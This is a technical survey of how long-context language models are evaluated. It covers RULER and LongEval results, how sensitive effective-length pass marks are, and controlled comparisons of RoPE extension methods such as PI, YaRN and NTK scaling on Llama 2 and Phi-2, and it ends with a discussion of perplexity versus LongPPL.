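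LMSYS Org's test suite, LongEval, has two tasks. In the coarse task, a user and a chatbot discuss a series of topics for 400 to 600 tokens each, and the model has to name the first topic. In the fine task, which Men and colleagues later used in their experiments on the RoPE base, the model has to find the number on one line of a long list. LMSYS Org scored only the answers that followed the instructions, so a reply like "sure, I will tell you the number" did not count as a retrieval failure. As a check, the group ran the original LLaMA models, which scored perfectly on both tasks below 2,000 tokens and close to zero beyond that length.

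MPT-7B-storywriter named the first topic barely half the time at 16,000 tokens, a fifth of its advertised length, and found the right line about 30% of the time. Its developers had fine-tuned it at 65,000 tokens, so 16,000 was well within its training length. RoPE scaling cannot explain the gap between claimed and usable length either, because MPT models do not use RoPE. Latent Space's *How to train a Million Context LLM* (2024), a podcast interview with written notes, explains that they use ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

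LMSYS Org built LongChat by applying PI, a form of RoPE scaling, with s = 8 to LLaMA models and fine-tuning them on user conversations of up to 16,000 tokens. The 13B version cost about $700 to train. On the line task, its accuracy was close to GPT-3.5's up to 12,000 tokens but dropped as the input approached 16,000. LMSYS Org suspected that this happened because the inputs were near the maximum fine-tuning length, and expected training on longer texts to reduce the drop.

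### Thirteen tasks and a pass mark

Both LongEval tasks are lookups. Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA designed RULER to cover other uses of a long text as well. Eight of its 13 tasks test retrieval, one tests tracing, two test aggregation and two test question answering.

One retrieval task hides four sentences in a series of essays. Each sentence gives a "magic number" for a different word, and the model has to return the number for one of the words. In the hardest version, such sentences make up the whole text, and long random codes replace the words and numbers.

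The tracing task scatters a chain of assignments through filler text. One line sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 to X1, and so on through four links. The model has to list all five variables that hold the value. For aggregation, the model might read a long numbered list in which ten words occur 30 times each and every other word occurs three times, and then have to name the ten, an answer that no single place in the text contains. The question-answering tasks use questions from the existing datasets SQuAD and HotpotQA, and place the paragraphs with the answers among other paragraphs from the same dataset.

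Hsieh and colleagues began with 18 task configurations and dropped those whose results correlated closely with another's, which left 13. They generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a model's score at each length is an average over 6,500 answers. To stop models from refusing or explaining, they ended each prompt with the opening words of the answer. They scored each response by how much of the correct answer appeared in it.

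To pass, a model's average score has to exceed 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B's chat version at 4,000 tokens. This pass mark is a convention with no theory behind it. Effective length therefore measures how long a text can get before a newer model does worse on it than a small model from 2023 does on a short text.

Since all 13 tasks count equally, retrieval accounts for 62% of the score, and a strong category can offset a weak one. Phi-3 medium, a 14B model from Microsoft, averaged 86.8% at 32,000 tokens and passed, although it scored below Llama 2's 4,000-token results in retrieval, tracing and aggregation. It passed because it scored almost ten points higher than Llama 2 in question answering. Llama 3.1 8B has an effective length of 32,000 tokens based on its average score. Applying the same rule within each category gives it 64,000 for retrieval and tracing, 128,000 for question answering,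 but 8,000 for aggregation.

### The 2024 results

All 17 models had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten of them passed at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length tested. Each of the other 16 scored below the pass mark at or before its claimed length.

Hsieh and colleagues list the claimed lengths but not the extension methods, though other sources give the methods for some models. Together AI's *Preparing for the era of 32K context* (2023) reports that the company extended the context length of Llama 2 7B by a factor of 8 with PI and trained the model on another 1.5 billion tokens. RULER tested the chat model that followed a month later, described in Together AI's *Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct* (2023). RULER also tested LongChat version 1.5, listed in the release notes of LMSYS Org's *FastChat* software as a Llama 2 model with a context of 32,000 tokens. The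 previous version used PI. LongAlpaca 13B was trained with LongLoRA, a method that uses less compute. Weights & Biases' *Scaling Llama 2 to 32k Tokens With LongLora* describes LongLoRA as sparser attention combined with scaled position embeddings.

Gradient extended Llama 3 70B's context from 8,000 tokens to about a million, a scale factor of 128. Featherless, which hosts the model, says on its page *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-Gradient-1048k* (2024) that the method was NTK-aware interpolation. According to Latent Space, Gradient raised the rotary base as it trained on progressively longer texts, and PromptLayer's *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-Gradient-1048k* describes the additional training as minimal. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report a similar staged increase for LWM, a 7B model with a claimed length of a million tokens. They also say that Llama 3.1 adopted YaRN.

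The table gives the RULER averages in percent. A dash marks a method or training length that neither RULER nor these accounts specify.

| Extension method | Model | Training length | Claimed | Effective | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | Together 7B | 32K | 32K | 4K | 88.2 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PI in the previous version | LongChat 7B | – | 32K | <4K | 84.7 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
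| Scaled positions (LongLoRA) | LongAlpaca 13B | – | 32K | <4K | 60.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware, in stages | Gradient Llama 3 70B | 1M | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
| Higher base, in stages | LWM 7B | 1M | 1M | <4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |
| YaRN-style | Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| YaRN-style | Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
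| Extrapolation at inference | Qwen2 72B | 32K | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| – | Yi 34B | 200K | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
| – | GLM4 9B | – | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| – | Command-R-plus 104B | – | 128K | 32K | 95.6 | 92.0 | 84.3 | 63.1 |
| – | Phi-3 medium 14B | – | 128K | 32K | 93.3 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| – | Mixtral 8x22B | – | 64K | 32K | 95.6 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 31.7 |
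| – | Mistral v0.2 7B | – | 32K | 16K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| – | DBRX | – | 32K | 8K | 95.1 | 63.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| – | GPT-4 | – | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| – | Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 1M | >128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |

These results are not enough to rank the extension methods, because the models differ in too many other ways. Together 7B and LongChat are small models built on Llama 2, while Gradient started from a model ten times larger and a generation newer.

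Together 7B's scores show two kinds of failure. They decline steadily from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, then fall to zero at 64,000. The theory of unseen angles predicts the zero, because PI with s = 8 keeps Llama 2's angles within their trained range only up to 32,768 tokens. The earlier decline needs another explanation, since every angle was in range and Together AI had trained the model on sequences of 32,000 tokens.

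None of the simpler tests showed this decline. Together AI measured perplexity per byte, which improved slightly with length, from 1.768 at 2,000 tokens to 1.742 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens the chat model answered 100% of the passkey questions and 99.8% of the plain needle questions in RULER. But between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, its variable tracking score fell from 89.2% to 16.6% and its aggregation score fell from 82.3% to 34.8%. Together AI did find a decline in one of its own experiments, in which the base model answered questions from a set of documents, only one of which held the answer. Its accuracy fell from 31.5% with 20 documents to 22.3% with 100, even though 100 documents averaged only 14,800 tokens.

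PI slows the fast pairs equally at every input length, so the slowing alone cannot explain why scores fall as inputs get longer. At 4,000 tokens, Together 7B scored 88.2%, more than the unstretched Llama 2. If the smaller angles between neighbouring tokens do cause the decline, they must do so in combination with length, perhaps because attention is divided among more keys in a long text. Too little training on long texts is another possible cause, and RULER's scores are not enough to separate the two.

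### Models trained at their full length

Several other models fell short of lengths at which their developers had trained them. Hsieh and colleagues report training lengths of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, 200,000 for Yi, and a million for both LWM and Gradient's model. So not every shortfall is a failure of extrapolation, since a model can be trained on texts of the full length and still use them poorly.

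The developers of Qwen2 72B trained it at 32,000 tokens and relied on extrapolation at inference for longer inputs. Its score fell by 14 points from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and by another 26 at 128,000. Yi, which was trained at lengths beyond the test range, lost only 4 and 6 points over the same steps. Full-length training may have helped Yi, but Llama 3.1 70B was also trained at full length and still fell by 22 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues also compared LWM models trained at different lengths and found that training at longer lengths usually, but not always, improved scores.

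The scores of Gradient's model varied widely with the test. Its release drew attention for near-perfect needle results, and Latent Space described the needle grid as "almost solid green across a million tokens" but called the needle test insufficient by itself. In RULER, the 70B version scored 97.8% on the plain needle task at 128,000 tokens. It averaged 84.9% over all eight retrieval tasks and scored 41.4% on aggregation.

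### Moving the pass mark

Gradient's model has an effective length of 16,000 tokens because it scored 85.4% at 32,000. A score 0.2 points higher would have raised its effective length to 32,000. With 6,500 answers, the standard error of a score near 85% can be as large as 0.44 points, so chance could have determined whether the model passed at 32,000.

A fixed pass mark also mixes how good a model is with how well it holds up as the text grows. LongAlpaca scored 60.6% at 4,000 tokens, far below the mark, so its effective length would be "under 4K" even if its score never declined. It scored only 8.5% on variable tracking at 4,000 tokens and 17.0% at 32,000, and these low scores have little to do with length. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for LWM, whose score starts low but falls relatively little at longer lengths.

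An alternative is to require a model to keep a certain share of the score it gets at 4,000 tokens. The table shows effective lengths recalculated from the published scores under two such rules and under a flat pass mark of 80%. It includes InternLM2.5 7B, which has a claimed length of a million tokens and which Hsieh and colleagues later added to their online leaderboard.

| Model | Pass mark 85.6% | 90% of own 4K score | 95% of own 4K score | Pass mark 80% |
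|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64K | 64K | 32K | 128K |
| GLM4 9B | 64K | 64K | 16K | 128K |
| Qwen2 72B | 32K | 32K | 32K | 32K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 32K | 16K | 64K |
| Gradient Llama 3 70B | 16K | 16K | 16K | 64K |
| Together 7B | 4K | 8K | 4K | 8K |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 4K | 32K | 16K | 32K |
| LWM 7B | <4K | 8K | 8K | 4K |
| LongChat 7B | <4K | 8K | 4K | 4K |
| LongAlpaca 13B | <4K | 16K | 4K | <4K |

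The 90% rule changes the effective length of only four of the original 17 models: LongAlpaca, LWM, LongChat and Together 7B. This agreement with RULER's own threshold of 85.6% is mostly a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that the measure is robust. The better models score about 95% at 4,000 tokens, and 90% of 95.1 is 85.6, so the two rules are nearly the same for them. The 95% rule changes the effective length of ten models, seven of them for the worse. With a flat pass mark of 80%, eleven models improve, and GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B reach their claimed lengths.

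How much a model's effective length changes with the pass mark depends on how steeply its scores fall. Qwen2's scores fall so steeply after 32,000 tokens that any pass mark from 80% to 94% gives the same effective length. InternLM2.5's scores decline slowly, from 88.1% at 4,000 tokens to 82.7% at 32,000, and it missed the pass mark at 8,000 by 0.1 points. Its effective length could reasonably be 4,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the definition. For a model like this, the full row of scores is much more informative than the effective length.

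Hsieh and colleagues offer two weighted averages for finer comparisons, one giving more weight to long inputs and the other to short ones. Qwen2 ranks fourth when short inputs count more and ninth when long inputs do, while GLM4 rises from sixth to third.

### What the wrong answers look like

To study the errors, Hsieh and colleagues ran Yi 34B on harder versions of the tasks, with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. It was almost perfect at finding one number for one word, but less reliable when the needle took another form. With inputs over 128,000 tokens, it sometimes returned only part of a 32-digit code. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. When several numbers belonged to the same word, Yi often repeated one of them and left out others.

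Among the retrieval tasks, decoys lowered accuracy the most. With a text made up entirely of needles, accuracy at 256,000 tokens was about 40 points lower, and the wrong answers often came from needles close to the right one. Yi seems to have found the right region but not the exact line. Similarly, a rough location is enough for LongEval's topic task, where the segments are long, but not for its line task, on which MPT-7B-storywriter did worse.

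In other tasks, Yi copied from its prompt instead of doing the task. The prompts for variable tracking and common words begin with a worked example. On the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi's outputs copied the answer from that example, which never happened with short inputs. When Hsieh and colleagues removed the example, Yi copied the beginning of the text instead. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of models to put a lot of attention weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. LWM and LongAlpaca also copied, as did Mixtral to a lesser extent. A low score on the common-words task may therefore reflect a failure to follow the instructions more than a failure to count.

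Mistral 7B failed differently, by answering from what it had learned in training instead of from the prompt. When asked for the most common words in a list, it sometimes gave "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the answer. Yi had the same problem in question answering. As distracting paragraphs were added, its accuracy approached the level it reached without any text, and some of its answers were the same as in that condition.

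Errors in variable tracking included empty answers and variables from other chains. Models that did not copy also made these errors, so copying cannot account for all of the decline.

### Limits of the benchmark

Hsieh and colleagues chose task settings that most models handle well at 4,000 tokens, so that a decline at longer lengths would be visible. They found that harder settings lowered scores even on short inputs, and left those results out. The effective lengths therefore apply to easy tasks, and models could fail at much shorter lengths on harder ones.

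RULER also gives one score per length, so unlike a needle grid, it does not show where in the text a model fails. The team did only preliminary tests of how much prompt wording matters. They could not check whether variable tracking or word counting predicts performance on real documents, because they lacked realistic tasks that are easy to grade. They recommend RULER as a quick check of behaviour and advise against preferring it to more realistic tests such as NoCha, which uses whole novels.

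### The leaderboard in 2026

By April 2026, the leaderboard that Hsieh and colleagues maintain had grown from 17 models to 44. Only one model in the original study scored above the pass mark at 128,000 tokens. Six models now do, and a seventh, Qwen3-32B, exactly equals the mark at 85.6%. The table lists those seven models and five others whose published effective lengths contradict their scores.

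| Model | Claimed | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length as listed | Effective length from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-large | 256K | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.1 | >128K | at least 128K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | >128K | at least 128K |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 1M | 94.9 | 94.9 | 92.2 | >128K | at least 128K |
| Qwen3-235B | 128K | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 | >128K | at least 128K |
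| Jamba-1.5-mini | 256K | 94.6 | 92.8 | 90.0 | >128K | at least 128K |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 128K | 93.6 | 91.7 | 88.2 | >128K | at least 128K |
| Qwen3-32B | 128K | 94.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | >128K | level with the mark at 128K |
| Qwen3-14B | 128K | 96.1 | 94.0 | 85.1 | >128K | 64K |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 1M | 91.1 | 90.4 | 84.4 | >128K | 64K |
| Qwen3-8B | 128K | 91.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 64K | 32K |
| Qwen3-4B | 128K | 87.8 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 64K | 32K |
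| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | 64K | 81.1 | 77.4 | – | 32K | 16K |

Even small models have improved quickly. Qwen3-4B scores 66.0% at 128,000 tokens, 12 points more than Qwen2 72B, which has 18 times as many parameters. The top entry, AI21's Jamba-1.5-large, combines a transformer's attention layers with state-space layers, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed state.

Two models made from Llama 3 8B suggest how much further training matters. Gradient's 8B version, with a claimed length of a million tokens, scores 69.5% at 128,000 tokens. ProLong, with a claimed length of 512,000, scores 81.6% after 40 billion tokens of additional training on a mix of long and short texts. Both started from the same pretrained model, so the 12-point difference must come from what their developers did afterwards, including their choice of rotary base as well as training data.

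FILM-7B is the only entry whose notes describe using YaRN without further training. It scores 86.9% at 32,000 tokens, its claimed length. With YaRN, it scores 70.1% at 64,000 and 27.1% at 128,000. YaRN therefore let the model keep working at twice its claimed length, but its score there was far below the passing threshold.

The newest models on the leaderboard are from 2025, and the only closed ones are GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the original study. Scores stop at 128,000 tokens, but some models now claim much longer contexts. For Qwen2.5-14B-1M, passing at 128,000 tokens confirms about an eighth of the claimed length. *From 128K to 4M* describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B that NVIDIA extended with YaRN and trained at one, two and four million tokens.

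## Llama 2 extended with YaRN and its rivals: the first claims and a controlled test

Llama 2 allows a fairer comparison of the stretching methods than RULER's leaderboard, whose models differ in many other ways. In 2023, Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2 to claimed lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. A year later, Lu and colleagues made separate 32,000-token versions of Llama 2 7B with YaRN, PI, NTK scaling and other methods, training each on the same data. YaRN performed best in its developers' experiments, but Lu and colleagues' YaRN model scored far below their PI model on RULER.

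### The YaRN models

For a length of 64,000 tokens, Peng and colleagues set s = 16 and fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models for 400 steps. Each step used 64 segments of 65,536 tokens from PG19, a collection of old books. That comes to 1.7 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the two trillion in Llama 2's pretraining. For 128,000 tokens, they raised s to 32 and trained the finished s = 16 models for another 200 steps on segments of the same length, because they lacked the compute to start again from Llama 2. They measured perplexity on ten Proof-pile documents and compared the results with those of two other models made from Llama 2.

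| Model | Method | s | 8,192 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 98,304 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together 7B | PI | 8 | 3.50 | 2.64 | >100 | >1,000 | >10,000 |
| Code Llama 7B | NTK-aware | 88.6 | 3.71 | 2.74 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.71 |
| YaRN 7B | YaRN | 16 | 3.51 | 2.65 | 2.42 | >10 | >10 |
| YaRN 7B | YaRN | 32 | 3.56 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Code Llama 13B | NTK-aware | 88.6 | 3.54 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 2.37 | 2.54 |
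| YaRN 13B | YaRN | 16 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.29 | >10 | >10 |
| YaRN 13B | YaRN | 32 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.23 | 2.24 |

With s = 32, the 7B model had a perplexity of 2.37 at 131,072 tokens, twice the length of any text it was fine-tuned on. With s = 16, its perplexity was slightly lower up to its nominal limit of 65,536 tokens, but it broke down beyond that, as the theory of unseen angles predicts. Peng and colleagues concluded that YaRN was the first method to extend Llama 2's effective context to 128,000 tokens.

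The perplexities support a narrower claim. The s = 32 models could still predict text at 131,072 tokens, but their perplexity was no lower than at 98,304, so the last quarter of the window did not help them. At 32,768 tokens, the PI model did as well as the YaRN models of the same size. YaRN's advantage was therefore a longer window and, in one comparison, faster training. When Peng and colleagues stretched Llama 2 7B to 8,192 tokens, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps, while a PI model took 1,000 steps to reach 3.34. The sample was only ten documents, all of them mathematical writing.

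Retrieval is a more direct test of whether a model can use distant text. Peng and colleagues ran ten passkey trials at each of several lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and reported that both s = 32 models averaged 99.4% accuracy across all the lengths. The published percentages are all consistent with lengths spaced 8,000 tokens apart, which would mean 160 trials and one miss per model. Each model had only ten trials at 128,000 tokens, and a model with a true accuracy of 74% at that length would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

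The s = 16 models did slightly worse, scoring 96.3% and 97.5% at up to 64,000 tokens. Their perplexity was no worse than that of the s = 32 models at those lengths, so Peng and colleagues suspected that the s = 16 models needed more training to learn retrieval. If the spacing was 8,000 tokens, the s = 16 models missed five of 160 trials and the s = 32 models missed two of 320. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence for undertraining is modest.

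Stretching lowered some scores on short texts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 13B model's score fell from 55.8% to 52.8% at s = 16 and to 51.9% at s = 32. Peng and colleagues describe the loss on four standard benchmarks as minimal, and on one of them, HellaSwag, the 7B models improved by up to a point.

### Code Llama beyond 100,000 tokens

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code, then raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned the models on sequences of 16,384 tokens. On large source files, perplexity fell steadily for every model size as the context grew to 100,000 tokens, then rose slightly.

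Peng and colleagues found the same turning point on Proof-pile. The 13B version's perplexity rose from 2.37 at 98,304 tokens to 2.54 at 131,072, but it could still find the passkey at 128,000 tokens, with an average accuracy of 99.4%. The 7B version stayed above their 80% accuracy threshold up to 112,000 tokens and averaged 94.3%. They concluded that the point of lowest perplexity does not fully describe a model's effective context, and suggested that perplexity may be a poor indicator of whether a model can attend to all the tokens in its window, although their own main claim for YaRN relied on perplexity.

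Rozière and colleagues had already run a harder retrieval test on the Code Llama models. They filled the prompt with valid Python code, inserted a short function that returned a number, and ended with a line of code that the model had to complete with that number. All the models did well at 16,000 tokens, except the 7B version when the function was at the very start. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy declined. The surrounding code resembled the target, whereas the filler in the passkey test is nothing like the key. This may explain why Code Llama's retrieval seemed to work at 128,000 tokens in the passkey test but weakened after 16,000 in this one.

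The longer window was still useful. Rozière and colleagues asked models to complete single lines in source files of varied length. The versions with long-context training had exact-match rates 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points higher than the earlier versions, which were given only the last 4,000 tokens.

### One base model and one set of data

Lu and colleagues started every version from the same Llama 2 7B checkpoint. They trained most on one billion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, sampled so that long documents were more common than usual. All the trained versions used the same learning rate. The comparison included CLEX, which learns how to scale the frequencies for a given length, and a version of NTK scaling applied without further training. The table gives the average RULER scores in percent.

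| Version of Llama 2 7B | Training length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unextended | 4K | 80.94 | – | – | – | – |
| NTK, no fine-tuning | 4K | 81.14 | 44.45 | 14.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| PI | 32K | 84.56 | 76.04 | 69.64 | 57.66 | 0.00 |
| Dynamic NTK | 32K | 86.58 | 77.75 | 70.01 | 59.42 | 46.26 |
| YaRN | 32K | 79.12 | 65.60 | 54.21 | 36.95 | 0.00 |
| CLEX | 32K | 50.18 | 63.93 | 64.35 | 52.17 | 30.61 |
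| Dynamic NTK | 64K | 86.60 | 76.34 | 69.56 | 60.03 | 49.31 |

If the pass mark is the unextended model's score at 4,000 tokens, no version passes at 8,000. PI and dynamic NTK have an effective length of 4,000 tokens, the same as before their windows were stretched eightfold, and YaRN falls just short even there. This standard is strict, since the PI model still scores 76% at 8,000 tokens, a length the unextended model cannot process at all.

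The gains of PI and dynamic NTK at 4,000 tokens are misleading in a different way. They come mostly from the variable tracking task, where the score rose from 57.7% to 96.6% with PI and 98.2% with dynamic NTK. Slowing the rotation is unlikely to help on texts that already fit the window, so the extra training probably caused the gains. An unstretched Llama 2 trained on the same billion tokens would have been a better baseline, and would probably have made the shortfall at 8,000 tokens look larger.

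PI and YaRN scored zero at 64,000 tokens because Lu and colleagues left both at s = 8, which covers only 32,768 tokens. For dynamic NTK, they raised the scale factor at 64,000 tokens from 29 to 61. PI and YaRN might have scored above zero with a higher s, so the zeros are not evidence that these methods cannot reach 64,000 tokens.

YaRN's score at 4,000 tokens is uncertain. The main results give 79.12 for YaRN and 50.18 for CLEX, but the breakdown by task swaps the two averages. Perplexity at that length (6.39 for YaRN and 6.62 for CLEX) fits the main results better, while the scores on one task, finding the most frequent words in a text, fit the breakdown better. Either way, YaRN scored below the unextended model.

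On the other tests, YaRN did about as well as PI. The two had almost identical perplexity on PG19 at 32,000 tokens. YaRN scored slightly higher on the needle test, 46.7% against 42.1%, averaged over a grid that extended beyond the training length. On LongBench's long-document tasks, PI averaged 33.48 and YaRN 33.45. But LongBench texts average only about 7,400 tokens, and the unextended model scored 32.92 on them with a 4,000-token window, so the benchmark is a weak test of performance at 32,000 tokens.

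### Why YaRN did worse than in its own paper

RULER's harder tasks explain much of the contrast with the passkey results. At 16,000 tokens, Lu and colleagues' YaRN model scored 100% on RULER's simplest retrieval task, the one closest to the passkey test, but only 7.4% on the hardest retrieval task, where the whole text consists of similar-looking needles with long codes. The same model can therefore have a near-perfect passkey score and a RULER average of 54%.

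However, PI did much better on the same tasks. At 8,000 tokens, YaRN scored 10 points lower than PI, and about 40% of this gap came from the frequent-words task, where YaRN scored 10.5% and PI 65.1%. At 32,000 tokens, the gap was 21 points, and YaRN scored lower on all 13 tasks.

The tuned scale factor for NTK cannot explain this gap either, because PI used the same untuned s = 8 as YaRN. The tuning does affect the comparison with NTK, because Lu and colleagues searched for a better factor only for that method. They settled on 29 for every input up to 32,000 tokens, so their "dynamic" scaling was fixed over that range. Some adjustment was necessary, because NTK-aware scaling of Llama 2 with s = 8 gives a window of only about 21,500 tokens by Liu and colleagues' formula for the critical dimension.

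The search also tests that formula more finely than the LLaMA 7B results do. The formula puts the limit at about 15,300 tokens for a factor of 5, 30,700 for 13 and 55,100 for 29. Lu and colleagues tried these factors on the model they had trained at 32,000 tokens. With a factor of 5, perplexity rose from 7.64 at 8,000 tokens to 10.36 at 16,000. With 13, it rose from 7.25 at 16,000 to 8.35 at 32,000, and with 29, from 6.82 at 32,000 to 9.11 at 64,000. Each rise appeared at the first tested length beyond the calculated limit, although the perplexities come from only two books.

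Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared training recipe may favour some methods over others. Their learning rate was the same as Peng and colleagues', so it is unlikely to be the cause. Other parts of the recipe differed. Lu and colleagues trained on one billion tokens instead of 1.7 billion, used a mixture of sources instead of books alone, and kept a running average of the model's weights. In the main comparison, they trained only one model per method, so the results do not show how much scores vary between training runs.

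Differences in training can produce a gap this large. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, also stretched Llama 2 7B to 32,000 tokens using PI with s = 8, but trained it for 200 steps on PG19. Its RULER score with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens was 22.1% after 50 steps, 31.8% after 100 and 35.7% after 200, still rising but 22 points below Lu and colleagues' PI model. PI at the same scale factor can therefore do as badly as YaRN did here when the training is different. This makes a single run weak evidence about a method, though it doesn't explain why YaRN fell behind PI on identical data.

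Another possibility is an implementation error. In Lu and colleagues' formula for YaRN, the attention temperature divides the rotation frequencies, whereas in Peng and colleagues' method it divides the attention scores. If the code followed Lu and colleagues' formula, it did not implement YaRN as designed, but the discrepancy may be only a notation error.

Whatever the cause, the YaRN model made little use of distant text when predicting tokens near the end of its window. Lu and colleagues compared predictions at each position with those of the original Llama 2, which read the text in separate chunks of 4,000 tokens. Past the first 4,000 tokens, YaRN at first did better than Llama 2, but at the longest contexts it did only about as well. Dynamic NTK kept its advantage over Llama 2. An average over all positions hides this difference between YaRN and Dynamic NTK.

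### A partial replication on Phi-2

Lu and colleagues repeated part of the study with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to check whether their results depended on Llama 2. Phi-2 has an original context length of 2,048 tokens, so a target of 32,000 tokens meant s = 16 instead of 8. They used 12 of the 13 RULER tasks.

| Version of Phi-2 | Perplexity at 32K | RULER at 2K | RULER at 8K | RULER at 32K |
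|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unextended | – | 83.73 | – | – |
| NTK, no fine-tuning | 12.58 | 83.98 | 18.09 | 0.06 |
| PI | 5.83 | 25.51 | 16.88 | 4.78 |
| Dynamic NTK, trained at 32K | 3.18 | 81.18 | 52.57 | 32.06 |
| CLEX | 3.42 | 75.33 | 53.56 | 25.46 |
| Dynamic NTK, trained at 64K | 3.47 | 78.73 | 47.56 | 25.66 |

Dynamic NTK again did best at 32,000 tokens. PI collapsed, losing 58 points even at 2,000 tokens, where the model needed no stretching. The higher scale factor is a likely reason, since Peng and colleagues report that earlier PI models began to degrade beyond about s = 8 even after fine-tuning. PI's strong result on Llama 2 may therefore hold only for moderate extensions.

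In the published Phi-2 results, all the fine-tuned versions scored below the unextended model at its original context length, and their scores fell much further as the text grew. This confirms the broader pattern, but the results do not include YaRN, so they can't confirm or contradict its poor performance on Llama 2.

### Does perplexity measure long-context ability?

Lu and colleagues also plotted perplexity against scores on the needle test, LongBench and RULER. They found a general correlation for methods with exact attention, in which each token can attend to every earlier one. Some earlier work had found no such correlation. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, a short paper from 2024, argues that perplexity may capture only how well a model handles local text. Lu and colleagues suggest that the earlier findings came from noisy data and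 uncontrolled comparisons.

Lu and colleagues make an exception for approximate attention. LM-Infinite, for example, lets each token attend only to a recent window and the first few tokens of the text. Without fine-tuning, it had a respectable perplexity of 6.71 at 32,000 tokens, but they found that its retrieval failed beyond 4,000.

Even for exact attention, the correlation between perplexity and RULER score depends on a single model. Across the six exact-attention versions of Llama 2, the averages published by Lu and colleagues give a correlation of −0.93 at 32,000 tokens, where −1 would be perfect. One of the six, the NTK version without fine-tuning, had a perplexity of 14.52 and scored 0.72% on RULER. Without it, the correlation is +0.10, or −0.23 using the slightly different perplexities that Lu and colleagues give elsewhere. The other five models have perplexities between 5.8 and 6.0,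 but their RULER scores range from 37% to 60%.

Perplexity did distinguish badly damaged models from working ones. Of the ten extended versions of Llama 2, including those with approximate attention, all five with a perplexity above 6 scored below 30% on RULER, and all five with a lower perplexity scored above 36%. On Phi-2, where the exact-attention versions differed much more in perplexity, it ranked them almost perfectly. But it could not distinguish PI from YaRN on Llama 2. Similarly, when Men and colleagues experimented with the RoPE base, perplexity hardly changed while retrieval accuracy fell sharply. They too used a single base model, so uncontrolled comparisons cannot explain the mismatch.

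Fang and colleagues blame the averaging. Under the usual sliding-window method, which *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) sets out in detail, every token in a document counts equally, including the many that a model can predict from the last few sentences. To find the tokens that need distant text, Fang and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without it:

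gain(x) = log P(x | all preceding text) − log P(x | the last K tokens)

In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2, which means that the full context made them more than 7.4 times as likely. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide large losses on a few crucial tokens, but not on a tenth of the text. If a model lost 2 units of log probability on 1% of tokens, its perplexity would rise by only 2%, for example from 5.85 to 5.97. The same loss on 10% of tokens would raise perplexity by 22%, which would be visible in any test.

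Their alternative, LongPPL, is the perplexity of the key tokens alone. A strong model, Qwen2 72B in the main experiment, selects tokens with a gain above 2 at K = 4,096 to which it assigns a probability of at least about 14% given the full text. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict however much text the model sees. Fang and colleagues computed both measures for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with benchmark scores. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores.

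| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

One of the nine was a 7B YaRN model with a claimed length of 128,000 tokens. It had the third-best ordinary perplexity, 4.20, but the worst LongPPL, and it still ranked last when Mistral Large 2 or Llama 3.1 8B selected the key tokens. This suggests that Lu and colleagues' YaRN model was not the only one to predict ordinary text well but make poor use of distant text.

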